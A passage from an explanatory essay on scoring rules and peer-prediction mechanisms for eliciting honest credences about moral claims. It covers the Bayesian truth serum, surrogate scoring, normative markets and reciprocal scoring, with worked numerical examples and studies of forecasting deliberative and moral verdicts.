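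A smaller version of this calculation works for the claim about meat. Suppose judges can state a credence of 10%, 50% or 90%. In a sympathetic population, 10%, 30% and 60% of judges hold these credences, respectively. In a sceptical population, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. A judge whose credence is 90% would expect the following information scores.

| Report | If the two populations start out equally likely | If the sympathetic one starts out at 20% |
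|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 90% | **+0.05** | **+0.04** |

In the second case she thinks the panel is probably sceptical, both before and after she considers her own view. Honesty is still her best choice, and the organiser doesn't need to know which case applies.

Brier's formula scores a 90% forecast of rain using the number 90 itself, whereas the truth serum uses only how many people gave each answer and how many the group expected to give it. The truth serum therefore treats "80%" and "90%" as separate categories, as unrelated as "red" and "blue", and the organiser needs an actual share and everyone's predicted share for each level of probability.

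A small group can't fill many categories. If 20 judges choose among eleven levels from 0% to 100%, each level gets fewer than two judges on average. Suppose one judge has said 90% and a second switches from 80% to 90%. The share at 90% doubles from 5% to 10%, which adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the information score for that answer. This is about seven times the score difference between reporting 90% and reporting 50% in the example above, so chance differences in which levels the judges chose would make the effect of honesty hard to see.

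Prelec's formula for finite groups adds one imaginary answer to each category so that none is empty. It also leaves out two judges' answers in each comparison, so on this panel 11 of the 29 answers counted would be imaginary. Witkowski and Parkes point out that predicting eleven shares is also more work for the judges. An organiser with a small panel would do better to offer three levels than eleven, but would learn less about each judge's credence.

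### When honesty stops paying

Prelec concedes that the incentive can fail in two situations. In one, a judge learns nothing about the others' opinions from her own answer. This could happen if a large recent poll had established that 75% of judges find the claim compelling. Assenters and dissenters would then make the same prediction, neither answer would be surprisingly common, and a judge would expect to score zero whatever she said. The incentive is also very weak when judges know the level of assent almost exactly. If everyone knew that it was either 74% or 76%, the dissenter's gain from honesty would fall from 0.30 to about 0.001. Judges may have nearly this much information on much-debated moral questions, where they have seen many polls.

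The method can also fail when people give the same answer for different reasons, because those reasons can lead them to different conclusions about everyone else. In Prelec's example, a visitor with unusual tastes who enjoys an art exhibition may conclude that most people won't, while a visitor with conventional tastes who enjoys it will conclude that most people will.

This can reward a lie. Suppose that a fifth of visitors have original tastes and that the exhibition is equally likely to be daring or conventional. A daring exhibition pleases 90% of the visitors with original tastes and 20% of the rest, while a conventional one pleases 30% of them and 80% of the rest. A visitor with original tastes who enjoyed the exhibition thinks it is probably daring, so she expects only 43% of visitors to like it. She expects the average prediction to be higher, at about 48%. Because she expects her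 opinion to be less common than predicted, she expects to score −0.16 points for truthfully saying that she liked the exhibition and +0.08 for saying that she didn't.

Prelec's remedy is to ask a more complete question. If visitors say whether their tastes are original as well as whether they liked the exhibition, each of the four possible answers implies something different about the crowd. The original visitor now does best by being honest, but only slightly. She expects 0.084 points for the truth and 0.079 for claiming to be a conventional visitor who disliked the exhibition.

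Moral claims have the same problem. A cattle farmer who finds the case against factory farming compelling might reason that if it persuades even him, it must persuade nearly everyone. An animal-rights campaigner who agrees with him learns much less about the panel from her own agreement, because she is used to being in a minority. The organiser could ask about occupation, diet or religion, but would have to guess which mattered, and each extra question multiplies the number of categories.

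The organiser no longer needs to know the prior, but the judges must still share one. The judge who grew up among cattle farmers starts from a different prior, so if she finds the claim compelling, she expects −0.14 points for truthfully saying "wrong" and +0.24 for saying "permissible", which still gives her a reason to lie.

The predictions can at least help reveal when judges don't share a prior. If they do share one, everyone who gives the same answer should make the same prediction, so wide disagreement among those predictions suggests that they don't. Lehmann notes that this would be easy to check but that no study has reported doing so, and that public datasets often show respondents with very different priors.

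### A version for three people

Prelec's theorems assume an unlimited number of respondents. They also hold for sufficiently large finite groups, but the size required depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes show that three people can be too few. In their example, a respondent who receives a "high" signal expects 76% of others to receive one too. In a very large group, she would expect an information score of 0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying. In a group of three, she expects a total score of −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying.

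The problem is that each comparison uses a single answer to represent the whole population. After the organiser adds the imaginary answers, one real "high" gives an actual share of two-thirds. If the person who gave it predicted that 76% of people would say "high", that answer looks surprisingly rare even though it was the only real answer counted. Scores can also fall without limit if someone predicts 0% or 100%.

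Their robust Bayesian truth serum asks the same two questions but combines the reports differently. To score Ann, the organiser needs Bea's prediction and Cal's answer:

1. The organiser takes the share of "wrong" answers that Bea predicted and measures its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
2. If Ann said "wrong", the organiser raises Bea's figure by that distance. If Ann said "permissible", the organiser lowers it by the same amount.
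3. The organiser treats the result as Ann's forecast of Cal's answer and scores it with a version of Brier's rule that runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.
4. Ann's own prediction earns a second score against Cal's answer under the same rule.

On the moral panel, Bea predicts 78% if she is an assenter and 66% if she is a dissenter.

| Bea's prediction | Forecast if Ann says "wrong" | Forecast if Ann says "permissible" | What Ann would believe as an assenter | What Ann would believe as a dissenter |
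|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 100% | 56% | 81% | 68% |
| 66% | 100% | 32% | 68% | 62% |

The last two columns give the probability that Ann would put on Cal saying "wrong" if she knew both her own signal and Bea's prediction. Neither available forecast matches this belief exactly, but reporting honestly always gives her the nearer one. For example, when Bea predicts 78%, a dissenting Ann would believe 68%, which is closer to 56% than to 100%. Under Brier's rule, the expected loss grows with the square of the distance between forecast and belief, so the nearer forecast is always better. The logarithmic score lacks this property, so it would not work here.

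Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme for any group of three or more with a common prior. Total scores always lie between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay the organiser.

In exchange, the scheme loses the original's defence against unanimity. If everybody says "wrong" and predicts that everybody will, they all get the maximum score of 2, whereas honest judges on the moral panel would average 1.58. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget, leaving one randomly chosen person out of the scoring, and giving that person whatever the others don't earn. The group then can't increase its total pay by colluding, although saying "wrong" together is still an equilibrium.

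The scheme also accepts only yes/no answers. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, lists several successors that relax one restriction or another. Radanovic and Faltings, for example, devised a version for small groups that allows more than two answers. It penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions, so the assumption of a common prior matters even more.

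An organiser who kept to yes/no answers could ask whether each judge's credence is above some level, such as 70%, but the judges may prefer another cut-off, as in the many-question schemes. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* analyses the robust version when people's impressions vary continuously and follow a bell curve. Whatever cut-off the organiser announces, people near it gain by shifting their answers, and the group drifts towards the one stable cut-off, at which half of all answers are "yes". There can be several stable cut-offs if people's impressions fall into three or more distinct clusters, but the organiser still can't choose where those cut-offs lie. A "yes" would then mean that a judge found the claim more compelling than judges typically do, which might require a credence of only 40% or as much as 95%.

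## Can a later verdict by other judges stand in for the answer?

The truth serum requires several people to answer the same question and predict one another's answers. An organiser could instead ask for a forecast of a single future event. Suppose a judge hears a debate about factory-farmed meat, then forecasts whether another judge, drawn at random from an agreed pool a month later, will endorse or reject the claim that buying the meat is wrong. Everyone will see that verdict, so the organiser can score the forecast with Brier's rule, just like a forecast of rain.

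A forecast of the verdict is not the same as a credence in the claim. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 70%, and she thinks a later judge would endorse the claim with a probability of 90% if it is true and 50% if it is false. The probability she gives to an endorsement is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Her best report is 78%, which is an honest forecast of the verdict. An organiser who knew the 90% and the 50% could recover her credence by working backwards:

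(0.78 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.7.

Without those two figures, a forecast of 78% could come from almost any credence.

| Chance she thinks a later judge would endorse the claim if it is true | If it is false | Credence behind a forecast of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 78% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 78% | 78% | Any |

Fallible judges also weaken the incentive to be careful. With the 90% and 50% judges, every credence from 0% to 100% produces a forecast between 50% and 90%. A forecaster who wanted to pass off a 70% credence as 90% would raise her forecast from 78% to 86% and worsen her expected Brier score by only 0.013 points. The same exaggeration about rain would worsen it by 0.08.

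### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the correction into the score, so that the forecaster can simply state her credence. Let *e*₊ be the chance that a later judge rejects a true claim, and *e*₋ the chance that a later judge endorses a false one. Let S(*q*, 1) and S(*q*, 0) be the ordinary scores for stating a credence of *q* when the claim is true and when it is false. The forecaster's surrogate score is

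- [(1 − *e*₋) S(*q*, 1) − *e*₊ S(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋) if the later judge endorses the claim, and
- [(1 − *e*₊) S(*q*, 0) − *e*₋ S(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋) if the later judge rejects it.

In the example, *e*₊ is 0.1 and *e*₋ is 0.5. A stated credence of 70% has a Brier score of 0.18 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false, so the surrogate score is −0.02 after an endorsement and 1.98 after a rejection. If the claim is true, these average 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.18. If it is false, they average 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.98. So on average, the forecaster gets the same score she would have received from someone who knew the answer.

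| Stated | Surrogate score, endorsed | Surrogate score, rejected | Expected surrogate score | Expected plain Brier score against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.02 | 1.98 | **0.42** | 0.36 |
| 78% | −0.18 | 2.62 | 0.43 | **0.34** |
| 90% | −0.38 | 3.62 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Lower scores are better, so the plain Brier score rewards reporting the forecast of 78%, and the surrogate score rewards reporting the credence of 70%. Under the surrogate score, exaggerating to 90% makes the expected score 0.08 points worse, the same as in the rain example.

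The surrogate score is noisier than the plain Brier score. For a stated credence of 70%, the plain Brier score differs by 0.80 points between a true claim and a false one, while the surrogate score differs by 2.00 between an endorsement and a rejection. The organiser would need about five times as many claims to measure a forecaster's average score as precisely. If the later judges endorsed 75% of true claims and 65% of false ones, the gap would grow to 8 points. If they endorsed true and false claims equally often, the formula would divide by zero, and Liu and colleagues' mechanism pays nothing in that case.

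The correction also assumes that the forecaster agrees with the organiser about how often the judges endorse true and false claims. Suppose she thinks they endorse 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while the organiser's formula still uses 90% and 50%. If her credence in a claim is 70%, she gives an endorsement a probability of 68%, and she does best by stating a credence of 45%.

A subtler condition is that, given the truth of the claim, the forecaster's own impression must give her no further information about the verdict. A photograph of a crowded shed might break this condition, because if it moved her, she may expect it to move the later judge too, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose she now puts the chance of an endorsement at 95% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Her credence in the claim is still 70%, but her best report under the surrogate score is now 100%.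 A debater who can sway the later judges creates the same problem. Liu and colleagues assume that forecasters have no such "side information", because they hold that no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without the answer if people have it.

### Finding the error rates without the answers

An organiser can estimate the error rates by asking several later judges about each of many claims and counting how often they agree. Let *p* be the share of the claims that are true. If the judges are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, then

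- one judge endorses a claim with probability α = *p*(1 − *e*₊) + (1 − *p*)*e*₋,
- two judges both endorse it with probability β = *p*(1 − *e*₊)² + (1 − *p*)*e*₋², and
- three judges all endorse it with probability γ = *p*(1 − *e*₊)³ + (1 − *p*)*e*₋³.

The organiser can calculate α, β and γ from the judges' answers, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose 60% of the claims are true and the judges endorse 90% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Over a long list, a single judge endorses 74% of claims (α), two judges both endorse 58.6% (β), and three all endorse 48.7% (γ). Liu and colleagues show that the two endorsement rates are the solutions of *x*² − *ax* + *b* = 0, where *a* = (γ − αβ) / (β − α²) and *b* = (αγ − β²) / (β − α²). In this example *a* is 1.4 and *b* is 0.45, so the solutions are 0.9 and 0.5. This gives the organiser both rates without revealing whether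 any particular claim is true. Agreement among four or more judges would add no information.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for cases where forecasters have no outside verdict to forecast, and they take the reference report from another forecaster's stated probability. They prove that, with enough people and questions, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information and each person follows the same rule on every question.

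Researchers tested surrogate scores on 14 sets of human forecasts about subjects such as geopolitics, trivia and the prices of artworks, where they could compare them with the real scores. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, the correlation between the two across forecasters exceeded 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets. None of the four rival methods did so in more than six. A majority vote was right on between 58% and 96% of the questions in these sets, but nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for moral claims.

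### One bit of moral knowledge

The counts of agreement do not show which endorsement rate belongs to the true claims. Suppose that only 40% of the claims are true, and that judges endorse 50% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The organiser would count the same 74%, 58.6% and 48.7%. To choose between these possibilities, Liu and colleagues need to know only whether more or less than half of the claims are true. If the organiser gets this wrong, the scores are reversed, and a forecaster with a credence of 70% does best by stating 30%.

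In science this bit is often easy to obtain. Liu and colleagues give the example of an organiser who knows whether most of a journal's studies replicate but not the replication rate. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project to test surrogate scoring on confidence in scientific claims.

For moral claims, the bit depends on how the organiser words the list. Changing "it is wrong to buy the meat" to "it is permissible to buy the meat" turns a true claim into a false one, or the reverse. If the organiser tried to be neutral by tossing a coin to choose each claim's wording, about half the claims would be true. The method does not work when exactly half are true, and when the share is close to half, the organiser could not be sure whether it was above or below.

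The organiser could add claims that almost everyone accepts, such as "it is wrong to torture animals for fun", until most of the list was surely true. But the method assumes that judges are equally reliable on every claim, and they are probably much more reliable on the easy ones.

Testing the judges only on claims with agreed answers runs into the same difficulty. Evaluators of AI systems already do something similar with AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's raw scores for how often it accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected scores are only as reliable as the judge and the calibration. Suppose that, in a test on easy moral claims, judges endorsed 98% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. If the organiser used those rates to correct the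 78% forecast about meat, the resulting credence would still be 78%.

A simpler assumption is that judges endorse true moral claims more often than false ones. That would tell us which rate is which, and many people would find it reasonable. But the verdicts can't support it, and anyone who suspects that all the judges share a moral blind spot will reject it.

Even an organiser who knows the bit may be measuring something other than truth. The three equations find the division of the claims into two groups that best explains the judges' agreement. On the earlier panel, where half the claims drew 90% assent and half drew 60%, the equations would return 90% and 60%. If the popular claims were slightly more numerous and the organiser believed that most of the list was true, the scores would treat the popular claims as true and the rest as false.

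### Betting on what evaluators will say

In law, Michael Abramowicz had proposed decisions based on forecasts of later judgments, first under the name "predictive decisionmaking" and then in the book *Predictocracy* (2008). The book's most ambitious proposal is the "normative market". In such a market, as *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*, a blog post introducing the book, explains, people forecast the normative assessment of a decision maker whom the organisers will pick at random from a group. If a town council used one to decide whether schools should stop serving factory-farmed meat, it would work like this:

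1. Traders bet on whether an evaluator would approve of the ban. The council subsidises the market so that traders can profit from doing research.
2. The council does what the market predicts the evaluator would want.
3. A random draw selects perhaps one decision in ten for evaluation. In the other nine cases, the traders get their money back.
4. For a selected decision, the council picks an evaluator at random, possibly years later. The evaluator listens to detailed arguments and gives a verdict with reasons.
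5. The verdict settles the bets.

Abramowicz's case for this begins with a trade-off. If everyone votes on everything, the voters represent the public but know little about each question, while a small committee can be well informed but unrepresentative. In a normative market, the evaluator can study one case in depth because few cases need a verdict. The traders don't know who the evaluator will be, so they must average over everyone who might be chosen. A single foolish verdict costs some traders money but changes no policy, because the council acted on the forecast.

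Abramowicz also expected evaluators to be more principled than ordinary officials. An official who wants a policy has a reason to argue that it fits the constitution, whereas an evaluator who considers the same question years later can no longer affect the policy. Interest groups would also find it harder to interfere, because a bribe paid after the decision comes too late to change it. They would have to convince traders beforehand that they were going to pay it. *Predictocracy (part 1)* (2008), a review of the book, objects that in many cases the evaluator will effectively belong to the interest group.

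Abramowicz did not need the judges' error rates, because a council that wants to act on its evaluators' considered opinion needs only a forecast of that opinion. Someone who wants to know a trader's credence that the ban is right has to solve the harder problem above.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the evaluators' opinions were worth forecasting. His *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* argues that voters are badly wrong about what policies do, that politicians pander to these illusions, and that they can distort judgments of past policies nearly as easily as judgments of future ones. Traders in a normative market would therefore have strong incentives to predict a mistaken verdict accurately. Hanson had proposed a rival system, futarchy, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and markets predict which policies would raise it. He argued that futarchy might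 add a few errors about values but would remove an enormous number about consequences.

Abramowicz replied that measures of national welfare are too noisy to show the effects of any but the very largest policies, and that legislators might define welfare badly. To isolate the disagreement, he imagined a policy that traders in one market expect to raise measured welfare and traders in another expect people to regret. He would tentatively suppose that the traders who forecast regret had noticed something the welfare measure left out. Hanson, by Abramowicz's account, would guess that those traders expected the evaluators to overlook one of the policy's real effects.

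In a last reply, Hanson said that intuitions about particular cases contain errors of value too. He compared moral judgment to fitting a curve to data, where noisier points call for a simpler curve. An organiser who took this seriously might trust a simple principle that explains most of the later verdicts about meat, eggs and leather more than any single verdict.

Hanson's alternative of betting on the facts would not settle a purely moral claim. His objection that a whole pool of evaluators may be wrong in the same direction still applies. Waiting helps only if the judges learn something relevant in the meantime.

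A market that grew out of the normative market now distributes money to open-source software. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes this market, in which people and bots bet on how much a jury would say each project contributes to the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The jury examines only some of the projects. A pilot covered 45 of them, with $350,000 in funding planned for a later round. The designers accept that a perfectly informed trader would price a project at its true value plus the jurors' expected bias, and they hope to remove the bias by hiding the jurors' identities. That would stop traders from exploiting one juror's quirks, but traders could still anticipate a bias common to everyone who might serve. The organisers couldn't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because its size can vary with the true value. With the judges in the example about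 meat, the forecast is 8 points above a credence of 70% but 32 points above a credence of 30%.

### Can anyone predict a considered judgment?

The verdicts most worth forecasting come from people who have read the evidence and thought about the arguments, but these slow verdicts are expensive. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict them from much cheaper snap judgments. Ought, the research organisation behind the project, describes it in *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a step towards training AI systems to imitate careful human deliberation.

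More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the first, they judged whether a quantity was larger or smaller than a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could look it up online. For each question, they gave a probability after 15 seconds on the first task or 30 on the second, and could then revise it twice. This took about four minutes in total per question on the first task and eight on the second. An algorithm then had to predict the final probabilities.

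The best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the estimation questions and 0.123 on the political ones, compared with 0.138 and 0.137 for always predicting 50%. It used neither the text of the question nor the identity of the person. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground, for three reasons:

- People's slow judgments were too similar to their fast ones, so there was little deliberation to predict.
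- Most people answered only a few questions, so the researchers couldn't separate real differences between people from noise.
- There were fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard.

They suggested choosing tasks where extra research steadily improves the answers, collecting more answers from each person, and using either millions of questions or a subject that language models already handle well. Today's language models largely meet the last requirement, since they can read a political claim and judge how difficult it is. The first two would still be a problem for a moral version. If people's opinions about meat hardly change after an hour's thought, a forecast of the slow verdict is little more than a forecast of the quick one.

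One comparison in the study shows that a verdict can be far from the truth. The researchers calculated the error of a "clairvoyant" who knew every correct answer and predicted that people would give it with complete confidence. The clairvoyant's error was 0.216 on estimation and 0.242 on politics, much higher than the error from predicting 50% every time. Knowing the truth helped only after the researchers adjusted for how uncertain people usually were.

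Forecasters can do better when they know the evaluator. *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial in which participants predicted what one researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution after about 45 minutes' work on each. She then investigated eight of them, chosen at random. Participants from a forecasting mailing list scored, on average, about as well as someone who puts 70% on an event that happens. Paid crowdworkers, who did not know who the evaluator was, scored about as badly as someone who puts 5% on an event that happens, and so did Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses.

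The trial was small, and Van Nostrand read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions removed, before reaching her conclusions. A combined forecast from the mailing-list group cost about 20% more than asking her directly, although most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question.

### Predicting moral verdicts

Deliberation can change moral and political opinions more than it changed people's estimates in Evans and colleagues' study. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that average opinion often shifts substantially. A forecaster might therefore have real shifts to predict, but AI systems have not proved good at predicting them so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*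 (2026) built AI agents from survey respondents' records and had them debate, in 83 groups of six, whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. A real deliberative poll had considered the same question in 2017. The agents reproduced neither the citizens' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

Over longer periods, moral opinion moves in partly predictable directions. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, asked people which general arguments support each side of an issue. Their theory is that almost everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. Opinions favoured by the widely accepted arguments should therefore become more common.

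They published their forecasts before the data came out. On the 60 issues in the 2021 survey, they predicted the direction of change correctly for 68%, or 76% after they left out 14 issues connected with sudden events such as the murder of George Floyd. The size of the changes was harder to predict. The typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, against 5.7 for assuming no change, and extending past trends did as well as their forecasts. When they applied the method to 2010 to 2018, the typical error was 4.5 points, against 6.7 for assuming no change. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, found that the same kinds of arguments predicted the direction of change on 33 issues across 94 societies.

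If opinion tends to move toward positions supported by appeals to harm, a forecaster paid on verdicts from 2040 could raise her forecast that judges will condemn factory farming simply because the case against it appeals to harm. She need not become any more convinced that the case is sound. The trend is also evidence about morality if she thinks later generations will be wiser, but not if she thinks they will merely have heard more arguments of one kind.

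Language models can already imitate quick moral verdicts on familiar cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowdworkers in the United States. Many people find its answers intuitive, but a model trained on this group's opinions may be poor at predicting what other judges will decide. Small changes in wording can also cause a model to make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models matched human judgments on 30 well-known scenarios but largely missed the difference between campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and rightfully convicted ones. All four, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are now well behind the best systems.

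Overconfidence may be the more lasting problem for a forecaster of verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that larger models' choices often match people's in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, but are almost deterministic where human answers are mixed. A model that put 99% on an endorsement with a true probability of 78% would have picked the likelier verdict, but its expected Brier score would be 0.43, compared with 0.34 if it had forecast 78%.

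## Can forecasters be scored only against one another?

An organiser who scores forecasts against a later verdict has to wait for that verdict. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. The prize increases as the squared distance between the prediction and the actual median decreases. They designed the method for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, or how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

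Lehmann calls this output agreement in groups, and output agreement rewards people for hiding unpopular opinions. Karger and colleagues hope to avoid that by choosing the groups carefully.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

In one example, three forecasters estimate the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, and the organiser can't reject the low-effort answers without already knowing the careful one.

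Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three will do it, but they don't need to know who. Everyone who does the work also expects anyone else who does it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

Bob might think as hard as Anna about the morality of factory-farmed meat and still expect her to reach a different conclusion. He would then score better by studying Anna's views than by thinking more about the question.

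When a prize depends on the median forecast, one careful person can't make up for a lazy team, because she can't move its median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, notes that if a tournament contains many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak forecasters' answer and everyone will converge on it.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they know that the other team doesn't. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. An original moral argument might be harder to find than an article, and it might not persuade the other team.

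### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the last day of that month, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The first group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, under what the researchers called Brier scoring. The second competed to be closest to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third, the researchers drew winners by lottery.

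| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| The panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Lower errors are better. The scale sets the unscored group's mean error at zero. That group's median error is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised the mean.

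On the main measure, the group scored against the panel and the group scored against outcomes were equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group. The secondary measure also counted people's high and low estimates, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. On that measure, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

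The participants had good reason to expect the panel to be accurate. Its members had long records on questions that had resolved, and they were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The instructions also told participants that being accurate was the best way to match the panel. Lehmann points out that this gave them a stronger incentive to be truthful than they would have had if they were predicting a group no more skilled than themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people try to be accurate when they are scored against a group they believe to be accurate, but it doesn't test what happens when nobody is scored against real outcomes.

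### Who could sit on a moral panel?

Nobody has a record of correct answers to moral questions. Organisers could turn to superforecasters if their skill with facts carries over to ethics, but that skill varies even between factual subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and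 43.5%.

The institute could find this weakness because the questions resolved. A moral panel might have one just as serious that nobody could detect.

Moral philosophers know the arguments better, but many have published their conclusions. Karger and colleagues want a panel whose political leanings are hard to guess, so that forecasters have to think about the question itself. Someone who knew that a panel was mostly utilitarian could predict its view of factory farming without considering whether that view was right.

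Karger and colleagues also describe a variant that uses known leanings. Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought about China and judged forecasters by how well they predicted each school's forecasts. In a moral version, forecasters could predict what utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would each conclude about eating meat. That would reward people for understanding views they reject, which could be useful in a judge. But forecasters would still have to decide how much weight each school deserved, and their scores wouldn't depend on that decision.

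### Ranking policies that nobody tried

Karger and colleagues' second study comes closer to the moral case, because its main questions could never resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then made the same estimate for each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. The difference between the two estimates gave the number of lives a policy would save. Each forecaster earned more for estimates close to the other team's medians.

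The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. When the researchers combined the teams, the best option was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the median forecaster expected to save 48,000 lives in 2020. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last, and was expected to save no lives that year.

Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research. The forecasters had ranked bans on large gatherings and contact tracing low, and studies found that the bans did relatively little and that the evidence for contact tracing was weak. But the forecasters had rated the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, while several studies found little evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten called the rankings broadly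 reasonable but said that even a perfect match wouldn't have been very impressive, because forecasters could have found the best existing study and copied its results.

The forecasts of total deaths, unlike the policy estimates, could be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance that the year's deaths would exceed 300,000. A ranking of policies can still be right when the total is wrong, but the teams' agreement about policies didn't mean they understood how bad the pandemic would get.

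After the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. The most common reason was that they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate. Four forecasters gave suspected bias on the other team as a reason.

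Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard and would trust them only where they prove useful, for example by making forecasts less erratic or by predicting measurable results. An organiser could check whether a moral panel's answers were erratic, but not whether they predicted measurable results, because there would be none.

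### Why equally informed forecasters hedge

Even a panel of honest and able people gives a forecaster a reason to shade her report if its members know no more than she does. Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 50% in the claim about meat, and each person then receives one private signal that points to the truth 80% of the time. A forecaster whose signal supports the claim now has a credence of 80%. She thinks there is a 68% chance that another person received the same signal and a 32% chance that they received the opposite one. She therefore expects that person's credence to average

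0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 61%.

If the organiser pays her to be close to that person's report, 61% is her best answer. If that person were better informed, her best answer would be closer to the truth.

| Honest reference report | Best report for someone with a credence of 80% |
|---|---|
| One person with one signal | 61% |
| The median of 17 people with one signal each | 68% |
| One person who has seen a very large number of signals | 80% |

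If two people with one signal each were scored against one another, each would expect the other to hedge and would therefore hedge further. Both reports would move towards 50%, the estimate both people started with. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model avoids this by assuming that forecasters begin with no idea of the answer, so that each person's signal is her best guess about both the truth and everyone else's estimate. That assumption is hard to accept for moral questions, because most people start with an opinion on them.

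### Using the last forecaster as the answer

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that gives the reference reporter more information than the people it scores. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with her own signal and states a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. An organiser who wants to score about 20 people and pay the last five a flat fee would set this at 1/25, or 4%.
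3. When the market closes, the last report becomes the reference report.
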